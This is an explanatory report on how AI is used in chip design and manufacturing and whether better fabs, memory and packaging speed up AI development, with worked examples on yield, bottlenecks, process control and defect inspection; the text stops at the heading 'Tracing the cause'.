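# Chip Manufacturing Gains from AI and Their Effect on the Speed of AI Development

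## What is the loop between chips and AI, and how is an AI chip made?

AI models run on chips, and the companies that design and make chips now use AI in their work. This suggests a feedback loop. Better AI improves the design and manufacture of chips, which leads to more chips or more capable ones. These chips provide more compute, the amount of calculation available for training, running and experimenting with AI models. More compute leads to better AI, which starts the next round.

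Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, who worked on AI for chip design at Google, left in 2025 to found Ricursive Intelligence, a Palo Alto company that aims to build the whole loop. According to The Star's *Silicon Valley wants to build AI that can improve AI on its own* (2026), they have raised $335 million from venture capital firms. Jon Peddie Research quotes Goldie on the plan, a "recursive loop" in which engineers train a stronger model on AI-designed chips, then use that model to design a better generation of chips. In its profile for the Design Automation Conference, a chip industry event, the company says its goal is artificial superintelligence.

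*How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 40% of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 27% from better chips and 33% from training for longer. Roughly two thirds of the growth therefore depended on chip designers and factories, while the rest required only running existing chips for longer. The estimate doesn't cover algorithms and data, which also affect how good a model is.

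The links in the middle are harder to judge from outside, because an AI chip passes through many hands before it calculates anything.

### Design and masks

An AI accelerator is a packaged processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. Its design starts from requirements for speed, power and cost. Engineers turn these into a plan of the chip's logic blocks and specify each block's behaviour in register-transfer-level code, which describes circuits. Electronic design automation (EDA) software then translates the code into a physical layout of transistors and wires. The fab, the factory that will make the chip on discs of silicon called wafers, supplies a design kit for a specific manufacturing process, so the designers are tied to that process early. Before sending off the files, they simulate the design, scan the code for errors and prove parts of the logic correct. IAPS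 says this work takes a year or longer for a cutting-edge AI chip, while Goldie says two to three years.

AI tools are used at nearly every stage of this process. *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026), from a US National Science Foundation workshop, lists possible uses: turning high-level descriptions into logic, laying out the logic, making the layout easier to manufacture, testing and verifying the result, and writing design code with language models. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips for other firms, wrote in its annual report for 2025 that it builds machine learning into the reference design procedures it offers customers. In November 2026 it previewed an AI Design Kit, which Shilov (2026), in *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*, described as agentic AI (software that carries out several steps of a job by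 itself) with foundry expertise.

A fab prints chips from masks, also called reticles, rather than directly from a file. Each mask holds the pattern for one printing step. ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, describes them as essentially projectors. Light picks up the pattern from the mask, optics shrink it onto the wafer, and the wafer then moves slightly so the machine can print the next copy.

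At such small sizes, light bends and blurs, so a mask with exactly the desired shape would print the wrong one. Engineers therefore deform the mask's pattern so that the distortions cancel, which is called computational lithography. In *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing*, Li (2023) describes how ASML does this with algorithmic models and data from test wafers. The calculations are very large, and NVIDIA (2026) announced that TSMC runs them on NVIDIA GPUs. Companies tend to list this among their uses of AI, although much of it consists of physics calculations run on AI hardware and need not involve a trained model.

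### Processing the wafer

The wafer is a slice of very pure silicon, usually 300 millimetres across. Machines first deposit a thin film of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material on it and coat the film with resist, a light-sensitive chemical. The lithography machine exposes the resist to ultraviolet light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres for the finest details. Developing then washes away part of the resist, and gases or chemical baths etch away the material this uncovers. Where the silicon needs different electrical properties, another machine shoots ions into it. Polishing with a chemical slurry removes excess material and flattens the surface.

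The fab repeats this cycle for dozens of layers, with transistors at the bottom and metal wiring above. IAPS counts hundreds of steps and Li counts thousands; the number depends on what counts as a step. Along the way, other machines measure the wafer and check it for defects, since an undetected fault in one layer wastes all the later work on that wafer.

TSMC's annual report names most of the places where AI enters at this stage, and they are quite different jobs:

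- Process control software adjusts a machine's settings to keep the results close to target.
- Virtual metrology estimates a wafer's measurements from the machine's own sensor readings, so that the fab does not have to measure every wafer.
- Failure detection looks in those readings for signs that a machine is drifting or about to break.
- Defect inspection uses image models to find flaws and sort them by type.
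- Yield analysis traces bad chips back to the step that spoiled them.
- Dispatching software decides which wafers go to which machine next.

According to NVIDIA, TSMC simulates the chemistry of new materials on GPUs before production starts and is exploring FabTwin, a virtual fab where planners can test machine layouts before installation. TSMC also reports using AI algorithms to shorten the learning curve on its newest processes, the period when engineers find out why so many early chips fail.

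### Testing, memory and packaging

A diamond saw cuts the finished wafer into individual chips, called dies, and testing identifies the good ones. To become an accelerator, a good processor die still needs memory that can supply data fast enough. For AI work, this means high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory chips.

SK hynix, Samsung and Micron are the three companies that make HBM. SK hynix describes drilling thousands of microscopic holes through each memory chip and running electrical connections through them to link the layers. The makers also have to thin the wafers, add tiny solder bumps and stack the fragile dies without warping them. ServeTheHome reported that SK hynix tests each stack before it leaves for packaging, so that a defective stack does not take up costly space in the final unit.

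Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM in one unit. TSMC's main version is CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Expansion*, the processor and memory are placed side by side on an interposer, a layer that carries the wiring between them. The interposer then goes onto a substrate, and the substrate onto a circuit board. In Nvidia's H100, an older but well-documented accelerator, one GPU die sits among six HBM stacks. Final tests include a "burn-in" at extreme temperatures and voltages. AI has reached this stage too. TSMC writes in *Engineering Performance Optimization* that it is extending its system of fault detection and process control from the wafer fabs to the packaging plants.

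After that, manufacturers mount the accelerators in servers and the servers in racks. The data centre adds networking, ordinary processors, cooling and power, and the accelerators provide compute only once the whole system is switched on.

### The vocabulary of a fab

A node is a generation of manufacturing process, such as TSMC's 3-nanometre N3. The number no longer measures a physical length, but a newer node fits more transistors into the same area and uses less power for the same work. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI accelerators of 2025 were made with 5-nanometre and 3-nanometre processes, while TSMC began volume production at 2 nanometres that year.

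Yield is the share of dies, stacks or packages that work. If a wafer carries 60 dies and 45 of them work, the yield is 75%. Yield depends on defect density, the average number of chip-disabling defects per square centimetre of wafer. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so the same defect density lowers yield more for AI processors, which are very large dies, than for smaller chips.

Throughput is the number of wafers that a machine or fab processes per unit of time, while cycle time is how long one wafer takes from start to finish. If a fab starts 1,000 wafers a week and each takes twelve weeks, 12,000 are in progress at once. Cutting the cycle time to ten weeks makes each wafer arrive two weeks sooner and yields a one-time gain of 2,000 wafers, as the number in progress falls to 10,000. After that, the fab still delivers 1,000 a week. A shorter cycle time mainly brings new designs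 and corrections to market earlier. For accelerators, Epoch AI places processor die production about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging about 8 weeks before, though its *AI Chip Components* assumes 12 weeks for the dies.

The binding constraint is the stage of supply that currently limits total output. An accelerator needs processor dies, HBM and packaging together. If the packaging plants can handle 100,000 units a month, a fab that makes 120,000 processor dies in that month leaves 20,000 unused. For the loop, this means an AI tool can work as its makers promise and still add no accelerators, if it improves a stage that isn't the limit. Epoch AI judged that packaging and HBM were the main limits in 2025. Rißka reported in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel* in June 2026 that TSMC expects to fall short of demand for AI chips for years.

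### More chips, better chips, more fabs

AI can add to the supply of compute in three ways, which differ in speed and in how far they can go.

AI can get more chips out of existing fabs. Better process control and defect inspection raise yield, and better maintenance and dispatching raise throughput. These gains can come fairly quickly because they don't require new construction. But yield cannot exceed 100%, and a machine cannot run more than 24 hours a day, so a fab that already runs well has little left to gain.

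It can also get better chips from the same wafers. A better design on an existing node does more calculation per die, and the fab needs only a new set of masks to make it. Moving to a new node brings larger improvements, but in practice much of the benefit arrives together with new buildings and machines. TSMC, for example, is expanding its bases for 2-nanometre production in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung and has begun building a separate 1.4-nanometre fab in Taichung.

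The remaining way is to build more fabs, along with more memory and packaging plants. This is the slowest way, but its only apparent limits are money, materials, energy and labour. AI can help a little by planning factory layouts, but to do most of the work it would need robots that can build and equip a fab. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly distinguishes a loop through chip technology from a loop through chip production, and describes a faster loop through software.

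### Three claims that run together

People often conflate three claims about the loop. The weakest is that AI helps make chips. A stronger claim is that this help leads to better AI. The strongest is that the effect is large enough for self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human researchers. Goldie's description of Ricursive's plan includes all three in one sentence.

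Few people dispute that AI helps to make chips. TSMC uses it throughout its fabs. The accounts come from TSMC and its suppliers, who have reason to praise the tools, but TSMC would probably not use them at this scale if they didn't help.

AI's help with chipmaking may not lead to better AI, because later steps can cancel out a gain. *Between Spark and Silicon* (Wang, 2026) shows how this can happen at the design stage. An AI agent may write circuit code in minutes, but engineers can accept the change only after checking that the circuit still behaves correctly and meets its physical limits. Changing one line can disrupt the timing across a large part of the chip. If agents produce variants faster than engineers and simulators can check them, the number of accepted changes may even fall. Wang cites a 2024 industry survey in which 75% of chip projects ran late and only 14% produced a working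 chip on the first manufacturing attempt, which suggests that writing code was seldom the only problem.

Some gains from better chip manufacturing can also go to products that aren't used to develop AI. TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, including chips for phones, cars and game consoles, and a general improvement in its factories benefits all of them. Only the share of the gains that reaches accelerators used to develop AI feeds back into the loop.

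Self-sustaining acceleration requires more than a working loop. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a better AI model raises chip output by 10%, the extra chips lead to a model that raises it by another 5%, the next round adds 2.5%, and so on. Every link in this loop works, but the total gain levels off a little above 20%, after which growth depends on outside inputs as it did before. If each round added 10% and took the same time, output would grow at a constant rate. For progress to speed up, the gains must get larger or the rounds shorter. Forethought's version of this condition is that doubling what goes into the loop must more than double what comes out.

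## How many more AI chips would a better-run factory deliver?

Since each accelerator design has a fixed recipe of processor dies, HBM stacks and one packaging slot, output equals the smallest number of units that any ingredient allows:

accelerators = P × min(good dies ÷ dies per unit, packaging slots, good stacks ÷ stacks per unit)

P is the packaging yield.

Suppose an accelerator needs two dies and eight HBM stacks. In a given month, the fab delivers enough good dies for 110,000 units, the memory makers deliver enough stacks for 104,000, and the packaging plant can handle 100,000. If every package works, output is 100,000. If an AI tool then gives the fab 10% more good dies, the extra 22,000 dies go into storage and output stays the same. A 10% increase in the packaging plant's capacity raises output by only 4%, because the memory runs out at 104,000 units.

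Better packaging yield adds accelerators whether logic wafers, packaging wafers or HBM is in short supply, because a failed package also wastes the dies and memory in it. Epoch AI therefore divides the need for all three by packaging yield. There isn't much left to gain, though. Epoch AI assumes yields of 95% to 99% for CoWoS-S, the mature version of TSMC's packaging, and somewhat less for CoWoS-L, the newer version that Nvidia's Blackwell chips use. Raising yield from 95% to 99% would deliver about 4% more accelerators.

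Over a year or two, designers can change how much memory a chip carries, and TSMC can move money between production stages. C.C. Wei, the company's chief executive, said in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it puts more money into tools for whichever stage is the bottleneck, sometimes the wafer fabs and sometimes packaging. A gain at a stage with spare capacity can therefore save money that TSMC can spend at the bottleneck, but this helps only if the spending adds capacity there quickly.

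### Where the shortage was in 2025

Epoch AI estimated unit sales of AI chips from company revenues, worked out what each chip contains and compared the totals with world supply. In 2025, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of CoWoS capacity and HBM, but only about 12% of advanced logic (wafers made with 3- to 5-nanometre processes). A more detailed version of the model, with different assumptions about production delays, gives about 87% for CoWoS, 90% for HBM and 10% for logic.

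Under either version, AI companies could get more logic wafers by outbidding phone makers, but they had hardly any other buyers left to outbid for packaging and HBM. Making more accelerators therefore required more total packaging and HBM capacity.

The limit also shifted from packaging to memory during the year. By Epoch AI's estimate, the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded from about 39,000 packaging wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 at the end of 2025, and the designers' share fell to between 83% and 86%. Their share of HBM rose from about two thirds in 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. Nvidia's newer chips need much more memory (288 gigabytes on a B300, compared with 80 on an H100), and US export controls had cut off many Chinese buyers.

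The quarterly figures are less certain than the annual ones, especially the 97%, which depends on guesses about Nvidia's year-end inventory. The annual estimates agree well with other estimates. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 69%, and the market research firm TrendForce puts it at 68%.

A factory improvement in 2025 would therefore have had very different effects depending on what the factory made. One percent more advanced logic, if all of it had gone to AI, would have raised AI's supply of processor dies by about 10% but added few or no accelerators. One percent more HBM would have raised AI's HBM supply by only about 1%, but late in the year nearly all of that increase would have led to more accelerators.

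### Where the shortage is in late 2026

By March 2026, logic wafers were no longer plentiful. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, named TSMC's N3 wafers as the main limit on AI chip supply. Nvidia, Google and Amazon were all moving their accelerators to N3 that year, as were the makers of the ordinary processors and networking chips in AI servers. The analysis forecast that AI would take just under 60% of N3 output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC could not add machines because it had no free cleanroom space. The analysis ranked memory as the next limit and described packaging as "tight but easing". TSMC plans its packaging capacity around the supply of N3 wafers, since packaging lines would stand idle without dies.

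On TSMC's July earnings call, Wei described packaging differently, as "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". The company welcomed Intel's competing technology, EMIB, and Wei argued that additional packaging from competitors would help TSMC sell more wafers. That argument makes sense only if some customers could get wafers but had no way to package them. Wei added that chip testers were also in short supply.

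Later reports describe shortages nearly everywhere. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reports that 3 and 2 nanometre wafers and CoWoS packaging were all scarce in the third quarter. On TSMC's next earnings call, in October, Wei could not say whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*). In early December, *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026) added optical components and circuit boards to the list. A few days later, Wei told a room of customers and toolmakers that "we have no extra wafers" and jokingly blamed the toolmakers (Shilov, 2026, *'Remember his face'*).

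The best evidence on memory is older. Chiam and colleagues did not expect the shortage to ease soon. HBM takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary memory, and nearly four times with the HBM4 generation. High prices also suggest a shortage. On the July call, Wei said he envied a memory maker's 86% gross margin.

N3 wafers are therefore the most likely binding constraint on AI chips as a whole at the end of 2026, with packaging and HBM close behind. The constraint may differ between customers, because each has its own allocation of wafers, packaging and memory. Power does not seem to be limiting chip sales so far. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei, who said in January 2026 that cloud companies reported planning their power supply five or six years earlier and described TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck.

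When packaging and memory are almost as scarce as wafers, they limit how many more accelerators a factory improvement can deliver. If they could support only 3% more accelerators than the current wafer supply does, a 10% gain in good dies would yield 3% more accelerators until packaging and memory supply also grew.

The wafer shortage should ease somewhat as new fabs open. 张's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of the October call, gives TSMC's schedule for N3: a fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027, one in Arizona in the third quarter of that year, and another in Tainan and one in Japan in 2028. TSMC also expects its yearly capacity at 2 nanometres to more than double in 2027. It is less certain that the company can get enough equipment. In July it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans, but in October it described the equipment supply as tight.

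### What a few more wafers are worth

In the meantime, TSMC is trying to get more wafers out of its existing fabs. It told investors in July and again in October that it was raising productivity at all its sites, but did not say by how much.

Even small gains would be valuable if everything else were available. *TSMC's 3nm Wafer Supply Remains Constrained For AI Customers* (Sohail, 2026) put N3 production at up to 175,000 wafers a month in June. At that rate, a 2% increase would be 3,500 more wafers a month, or 42,000 a year.

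Chiam and colleagues calculated that if phone makers gave up a quarter of their N3 wafers for 2026, about 109,000, AI companies could use them to make roughly 0.7 million of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. At the same rate, 42,000 wafers would make about a quarter of a million Rubin GPUs or over half a million TPUs a year. If AI uses 60% of N3 wafers and gets all of the additional ones, its supply rises by 3.3% rather than 2%.

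This is the favourable case. The additional dies would still need memory and packaging, as Chiam and colleagues point out for the phone wafers. TSMC would also have to use every additional wafer for accelerators, even though other customers are short of N3 capacity too.

### Fewer defects, more dies

A fab can also get more good dies from each wafer. How many more depends on the size of the die. Suppose that chip-killing defects land on the wafer at random and independently of each other, with an average density D per square centimetre. A die with area A then receives A × D defects on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events, gives the chance that the die receives none, which is its yield:

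Y = e^(−A × D)

A die of 8 square centimetres, about the size of the processor in Nvidia's H100, has 0.8 defects on average when the defect density is 0.10 per square centimetre, and the yield is 45%. If the fab removes a fifth of the defects, the density falls to 0.08 and the yield rises to 53%, which means 17% more good dies. On a wafer with room for 60 dies, about 32 work instead of 27.

In the same fab, the yield of a 1 square centimetre die, roughly the size of a phone processor, rises from 90% to 92%, which means only 2% more working chips. An improvement that reaches all of TSMC's customers can therefore still help AI chips far more than most other products.

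Real defects tend to cluster, for example when a machine scratches one part of a wafer. Several defects may then hit the same die. A die can fail only once, so clustering spares other dies. The negative binomial formula takes this into account:

Y = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

A low α means strong clustering, and as α grows the yield approaches the Poisson value. With α = 2, the same improvement raises the yield of the large die from 51% to 57%, which is 12% more good dies, compared with 17% under the Poisson formula. For any given defect density, the Poisson formula therefore overstates both the yield lost to defects and the gain from reducing them.

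The table shows the Poisson yields as the fab becomes cleaner in equal steps.

| Defects per cm² | Share of remaining defects removed | Yield of an 8 cm² die | Yield of a 1 cm² die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | – | 45% | 90% |
| 0.08 | 20% | 53% | 92% |
| 0.06 | 25% | 62% | 94% |
| 0.04 | 33% | 73% | 96% |
| 0.02 | 50% | 85% | 98% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each step brings 17% more large dies, but engineers have to remove a growing share of the remaining defects. Going from 0.10 to 0.08 means eliminating a fifth of the defects, while going from 0.04 to 0.02 means eliminating half. The remaining defects are probably also harder to remove, since engineers tend to fix the frequent and obvious causes first.

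Neither TSMC nor its customers publish the yields of AI processors. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50% to 85% for advanced nodes, with lower values for larger dies. Perfect manufacturing would double the number of good dies if the current yield is 50%, but add only 18% if it is 85%.

### Selling dies with broken parts

These formulas count a die with a single defect as worthless, but chip companies sell many such dies. An AI processor consists largely of identical computing blocks, and a company can switch off the broken ones. The full H100 design, for instance, has 144 blocks and the main version uses 132, so up to 12 can fail before Nvidia has to discard the die or sell it as a weaker product.

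This practice, which engineers call harvesting or binning, removes much of the gain from fewer defects. Suppose the company can switch off defective blocks in three quarters of the die's 8 square centimetres, and the design has enough spares. Then only a defect in the other 2 square centimetres ruins the die. Cutting defects from 0.10 to 0.08 per square centimetre raises the share of dies the company can sell from 82% to 85%, so the fab delivers 4% more dies, compared with 17% more without harvesting.

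The three quarters is an invented figure, and the true share varies between designs. Some defects also do damage beyond their own block, for example by short-circuiting the power supply. The calculation still shows why a company can't use the Poisson formula to estimate additional accelerators from its defect data without first knowing which defective dies it was already selling.

Some of the lost gain can be recovered as more computing power per accelerator. With fewer defects, more dies have all their blocks intact, so the company can sell a version with more blocks switched on. The number of accelerators rises only a little. This may even be the better result when packaging or HBM limits production, because a more powerful processor uses the same packaging slot and can use the same memory.

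### Stacks of memory

Small failure rates compound in an HBM stack. If each of 12 layers has a 99% chance of surviving the stacking process, and one failed layer ruins the stack, the stack yield is 0.99^12, or 89%. Raising each layer's yield by half a percentage point, to 99.5%, raises the stack yield to 94%, which means about 6% more good stacks.

The effect grows with the height of the stack. The same improvement gives 4% more stacks with 8 layers and over 8% more with 16. Taller stacks are becoming more common. Chiam and colleagues report that Amazon's Trainium3 and one of Google's TPU v8 models use 12 layers, where their predecessors used 8. If each layer has a 99% yield, this change alone lowers the stack's yield from 92% to 89%. Better process control may have to make up for such losses before it adds any stacks.

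A stack with 12 working layers also has to be fast enough for the accelerator that will use it. Nvidia and others want HBM4 to transfer about 11 gigabits per second through each pin, and Chiam and colleagues write that memory makers struggle to reach this speed at acceptable yields. Customers could get more memory by accepting a lower speed, so yield depends partly on what they demand.

Even then, more memory does not mean proportionally more accelerators. Nvidia's move from Blackwell to Blackwell Ultra and Rubin raises the amount of HBM per GPU by 50%, so a memory maker that delivers 6% more gigabytes in the same period can supply fewer GPUs than before, although each one is better. Memory makers can also use their gains for other products. As of March 2026, ordinary server memory had become about as profitable as HBM under existing contracts, so a company with better yields had no strong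 reason to use the additional wafers for AI accelerators.

### The slowest machine sets the pace

The minimum rule applies within a fab too. A wafer passes through many types of machine, and the type with the least capacity relative to its workload limits the output of the whole line. Suppose a fab's lithography machines can handle 1,000 wafers a week, its etching machines 1,100 and its deposition machines 1,200. Speeding up deposition would not raise output. If better maintenance gives the lithography machines 15% more running time, output rises by only 10%, because etching then becomes the limit.

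Breakdowns follow the same pattern. When the lithography machines in this example stop for an hour, the fab loses an hour of output that it can't recover. When an etching machine stops, it can usually catch up later if enough wafers are waiting at lithography to keep those machines busy. The average uptime of all machines is therefore a poor guide to output. A tool that prevents many breakdowns at machines with spare capacity may save repair costs and shorten waiting times without increasing the number of wafers produced.

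Each wafer returns to the same machines for many layers, so engineers can also relieve the bottleneck by reducing the number of passes. If a simpler process cuts the exposures each wafer needs on the scarcest machines from 25 to 20, the fab can make 25% more wafers without running any machine faster. Chiam and colleagues report that TSMC's N3E process needs far fewer exposures with extreme ultraviolet light than the original N3, and that TSMC moves some process layers to other fabs to free N3 capacity. TSMC says it also converts 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre production.

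Early detection of defects matters for the same reason. If the fab finds a ruined wafer before it reaches the bottleneck, a good wafer can take its place. Finding it afterwards saves some materials and later processing, but the fab has already used scarce machine time on it.

### Where the gains end

Yield and uptime cannot exceed 100%, which limits the total gain. Suppose a fab has a die yield of 60%, its bottleneck machines run 90% of the time, and 97% of packages work. Raising all three to 100% would multiply output by 1.67 × 1.11 × 1.03, or about 1.9, if memory and packaging capacity kept up. No fab will reach that, since machines need maintenance and some defects will always remain.

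Epoch AI estimates that TSMC's packaging capacity grew by a factor of 1.7 in 2025. At that pace, the whole gain from perfect operation would equal about 15 months of expansion, and a more realistic gain of 10% would equal a little over two months. Even the smaller gain is a lot for a company that can't get new fabs any sooner.

TSMC has already captured some of the available gain. Chiam and colleagues expected it to run its N3 lines at over 100% of capacity in the second half of 2026. This is possible because a fab's official capacity is a planning figure, which the fab can exceed by running its machines harder than planned. The expected rate suggests that TSMC had already made many of the easier improvements, with or without AI.

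The number of wafers a machine handles per hour isn't capped at 100%, so faster machines can keep adding output for longer. But large increases usually require new or rebuilt equipment, which toolmakers have to develop and deliver.

A gain in yield or uptime raises a fab's output once but doesn't change how fast it grows afterwards. If output grows by 50% a year, it goes from 100 to 150 and then to 225. With a tool that raises output by 10%, it goes from 110 to 165 and then to about 248, which is 10% higher each year but still growing by 50%. To raise the growth rate, the tool would have to deliver another gain every year, and each gain would leave less room for the next.

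Yields start low again with each new process node, which restores part of the room for improvement. AI that helps engineers find the causes of failure faster could bring a gain with every generation. But if it brings each node to a good yield six months sooner, the lead stays at six months unless the next node also starts earlier.

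## How does AI control process steps and catch defects, and what does it gain?

A fab loses dies when a process step drifts from its target, and when particles, scratches or faulty machines damage the wafer. Engineers used statistics to reduce both problems long before machine learning, so the gain from AI is only what it adds to those older methods.

### Correcting the recipe between runs

An etching machine removes material at a rate that changes as residue builds up on the chamber walls, parts wear out, and technicians clean or replace them. If the recipe (the machine's settings for a step) stayed fixed, the etch depth would slowly drift off target. Run-to-run control corrects for this by adjusting the recipe after each run, which may be one wafer or a whole batch.

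Ai, Wong and Jang (2015), in *Stability analysis of semiconductor manufacturing process with EWMA run-to-run controllers*, set out the usual method. It models the step as a straight line:

Y = b × u + a

For etching, Y is the depth, u the etch time, b the depth gained per second, and a an offset that stands for the drift. After a run, the fab measures the depth and updates its estimate of the offset:

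new a = ω × (Y − b × u) + (1 − ω) × old a

The first bracket is the offset that the latest measurement implies, and ω, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight it receives. Each update keeps part of the old estimate, so the influence of earlier measurements fades exponentially. Engineers call this an exponentially weighted moving average. The controller then chooses the etch time that should hit the target depth T:

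next u = (T − new a) ÷ b

Suppose the target is 100 nanometres, the machine etches 2 nanometres per second, and ω is 0.5. The estimated offset is zero at first, so the controller sets the etch time to 50 seconds. But the chamber has started to etch 4 nanometres too little.

| Run | Etch time | Measured depth | New estimate of the offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 s | 96 nm | −2 nm |
| 2 | 51 s | 98 nm | −3 nm |
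| 3 | 51.5 s | 99 nm | −3.5 nm |
| 4 | 51.75 s | 99.5 nm | −3.75 nm |

The error halves with each run. Setting ω to 1 would correct it in one run, but the controller would also react to every random measurement error.

Measurements often arrive late because fabs usually measure wafers on a separate instrument, and operators sometimes skip the measurement. If the first result in this example arrives after three more wafers have gone through, those three will also be 4 nanometres too shallow. Late corrections can also overshoot if the machine responds more strongly than the model assumes. Ai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the range of stable settings shrinks as the delay and the model's error grow.

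Switching products also makes control harder, because the same machine may etch different chip patterns at different rates. If the controller keeps one offset per machine, measurements of one product make its correction for the next less accurate. Keeping a separate offset for each product solves this, but each offset goes out of date while the fab makes other products, so the first wafers after a long break can miss the target by a lot. This probably affects AI accelerators less than most chips, since fabs make them in large and steady volumes.

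None of this requires AI, but machine learning can supply measurements the controller lacks and detect faults that a single offset doesn't describe.

### Predicting the measurement

A virtual metrology model predicts a quantity such as etch depth or film thickness from the temperatures, pressures, gas flows and light emissions that a machine recorded while processing a wafer. The controller can then correct the recipe without waiting for a physical measurement. Engineers train the model on past wafers that have both sensor data and real measurements, and they typically need hundreds or thousands of these wafers for each process.

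A model trained once soon goes out of date. *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) shows this with two industrial etching datasets, of 899 and 5,798 wafers. The team, which includes engineers from Samsung Electronics, trained several models on the earliest quarter of each dataset and kept the latest 60% for a final test. In both tests, an ordinary linear model did worse than simply predicting the test wafers' average for every wafer. The team's own method, which updates itself after every wafer, explained 96% of the variation in the smaller dataset and 21% in the larger one.

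The method explained only 19% of the variation in an earlier test period from the same dataset, so much of the later 96% probably comes from following a large jump in the true values. The method also received each wafer's real measurement right after predicting it. It would have far fewer measurements to learn from in a fab that uses virtual metrology to skip them.

Most of the improvement came from simple running averages of recent errors for each machine and chamber. This is essentially the technique in the run-to-run formula. Without the averages, the method did worse than the constant guess on both datasets.

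Li, Hsieh and Cheng (2026), in *Can Semiconductor Virtual Metrology Work with an Off-the-Shelf Model?*, tried to avoid training a new model for every process. They used TabPFN-3.5, a model pretrained on artificial data tables, which can predict measurements for new wafers from a set of measured ones without further training. On 3,622 samples from six production conditions, it had a lower average error than all eight competing models, but its error was still between 35% and 69% of the standard deviation of the measured values. If those values follow a bell curve, always guessing the average gives an error of about 80% of the standard deviation, so in three of the six conditions the best model was only 14% to 20% better than guessing the average. The test also mixed early and late wafers, so the results may be worse on future production.

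A working model can become much less accurate when a fab introduces a new product. Li and colleagues describe an etching line where the existing model's average error rose from 10 to 44 after a new product was introduced, even though the recipe stayed the same. Many fabs train separate models for each product or chamber, but this leaves less data for each, and *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) notes that such models often transfer poorly to other groups. When data is scarce, accuracy also depends on which wafers are in the sample. When Li and colleagues gave TabPFN only 30 measured wafers as examples, its error in one condition ranged from 0.43 to 0.79 across samples.

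### Detecting faults from sensor traces

Chipmakers traditionally detect faults in the same sensor data by setting an upper and lower limit for each sensor. This worked when a chamber had dozens of sensors, but Bahadur and da Silva of SEMI, the chip industry's trade association, write that leading machines now have hundreds of sensor channels. If each of 300 sensors gives a false alarm on one run in a thousand, independently of the others, 26% of healthy runs trigger at least one alarm. Wider limits would reduce the false alarms but let small faults through.

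Machine learning models can instead learn how the sensors normally move together. For example, a chamber's pressure and the position of its exhaust valve may both be within their limits while the valve is open unusually far for that pressure, which could mean air is leaking in. SEMI's account of a workshop it held in March 2026 describes a related method, which learns a "golden trajectory" for a sensor signal, along with the trajectory's uncertainty, and scores new runs by their distance from it.

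Fabs also compare machines of the same type, since a wafer should come out the same from each. Matching the machines' settings isn't enough because it ignores ageing parts, changing recipes and the mix of products, according to *Tool-to-Tool Matching Analysis Based Difference Score Computation Methods for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025). In that paper, Bharadwaja H., Jandial and colleagues at Samsung in Bangalore develop scores for how much the machines differ.

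These models train mainly on data from healthy runs, which a fab has plenty of. Identifying which fault has occurred is harder because it takes labelled examples of each fault, and a serious one may have happened only a few times. A normal run also looks different for each product. In *Detecting Defective Wafers Via Modular Networks*, Zhang, Baker and colleagues (2025) report that existing models commonly generalise poorly for this reason. Their own model has modules for the stages of manufacturing and can combine them to suit different kinds of wafers.

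### Finding and sorting defects in images

Many defects leave no clear sign in the sensor data, so fabs also photograph their wafers, often with electron microscopes. Image models then sort the defects, having learned from pictures that experts labelled as particles, scratches, broken lines and so on. Large chipmakers have many labelled pictures. Micron's system compares new images with two million stored ones.

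Using a pretrained model can greatly reduce the number of images needed to classify defects. In *Semiconductor SEM Image Defect Classification Using Supervised and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025), IBM researchers adapted DinoV2, a general vision model, to electron microscope images from the company's fab in Albany, New York. Their dataset had over 7,400 images covering 11 types of defects. They reached more than 90% accuracy with fewer than 15 images per type.

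When defects are rare, most alarms can still be false even with this kind of accuracy. Suppose one image in 1,000 shows a dangerous defect, and a model catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the other images. Among 100,000 images, it finds 90 of the 100 dangerous defects but also raises 999 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve is real.

A new process also produces defects that nobody has labelled yet. One solution is to train a model only on clean images and have it highlight whatever deviates from them, which *Evaluating Modern Visual Anomaly Detection Approaches in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2025) tests on chip images. Another is to group unfamiliar defects into new types automatically. *Image-Intrinsic Priors for Integrated Circuit Defect Detection and Novel Class Discovery* (2025) presents a system that does this, and engineers at a company called Amedac use it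 to review microscope images in production. A third, part of Micron's programme at the trade fair SEMICON Taiwan, is to fill gaps in the training data with artificial defect images.

Finding a defect doesn't repair the die, so inspection raises output only if it saves scarce machine time, the fab can rework the wafer, or engineers find the cause before it ruins many more wafers.

### Tracing the cause

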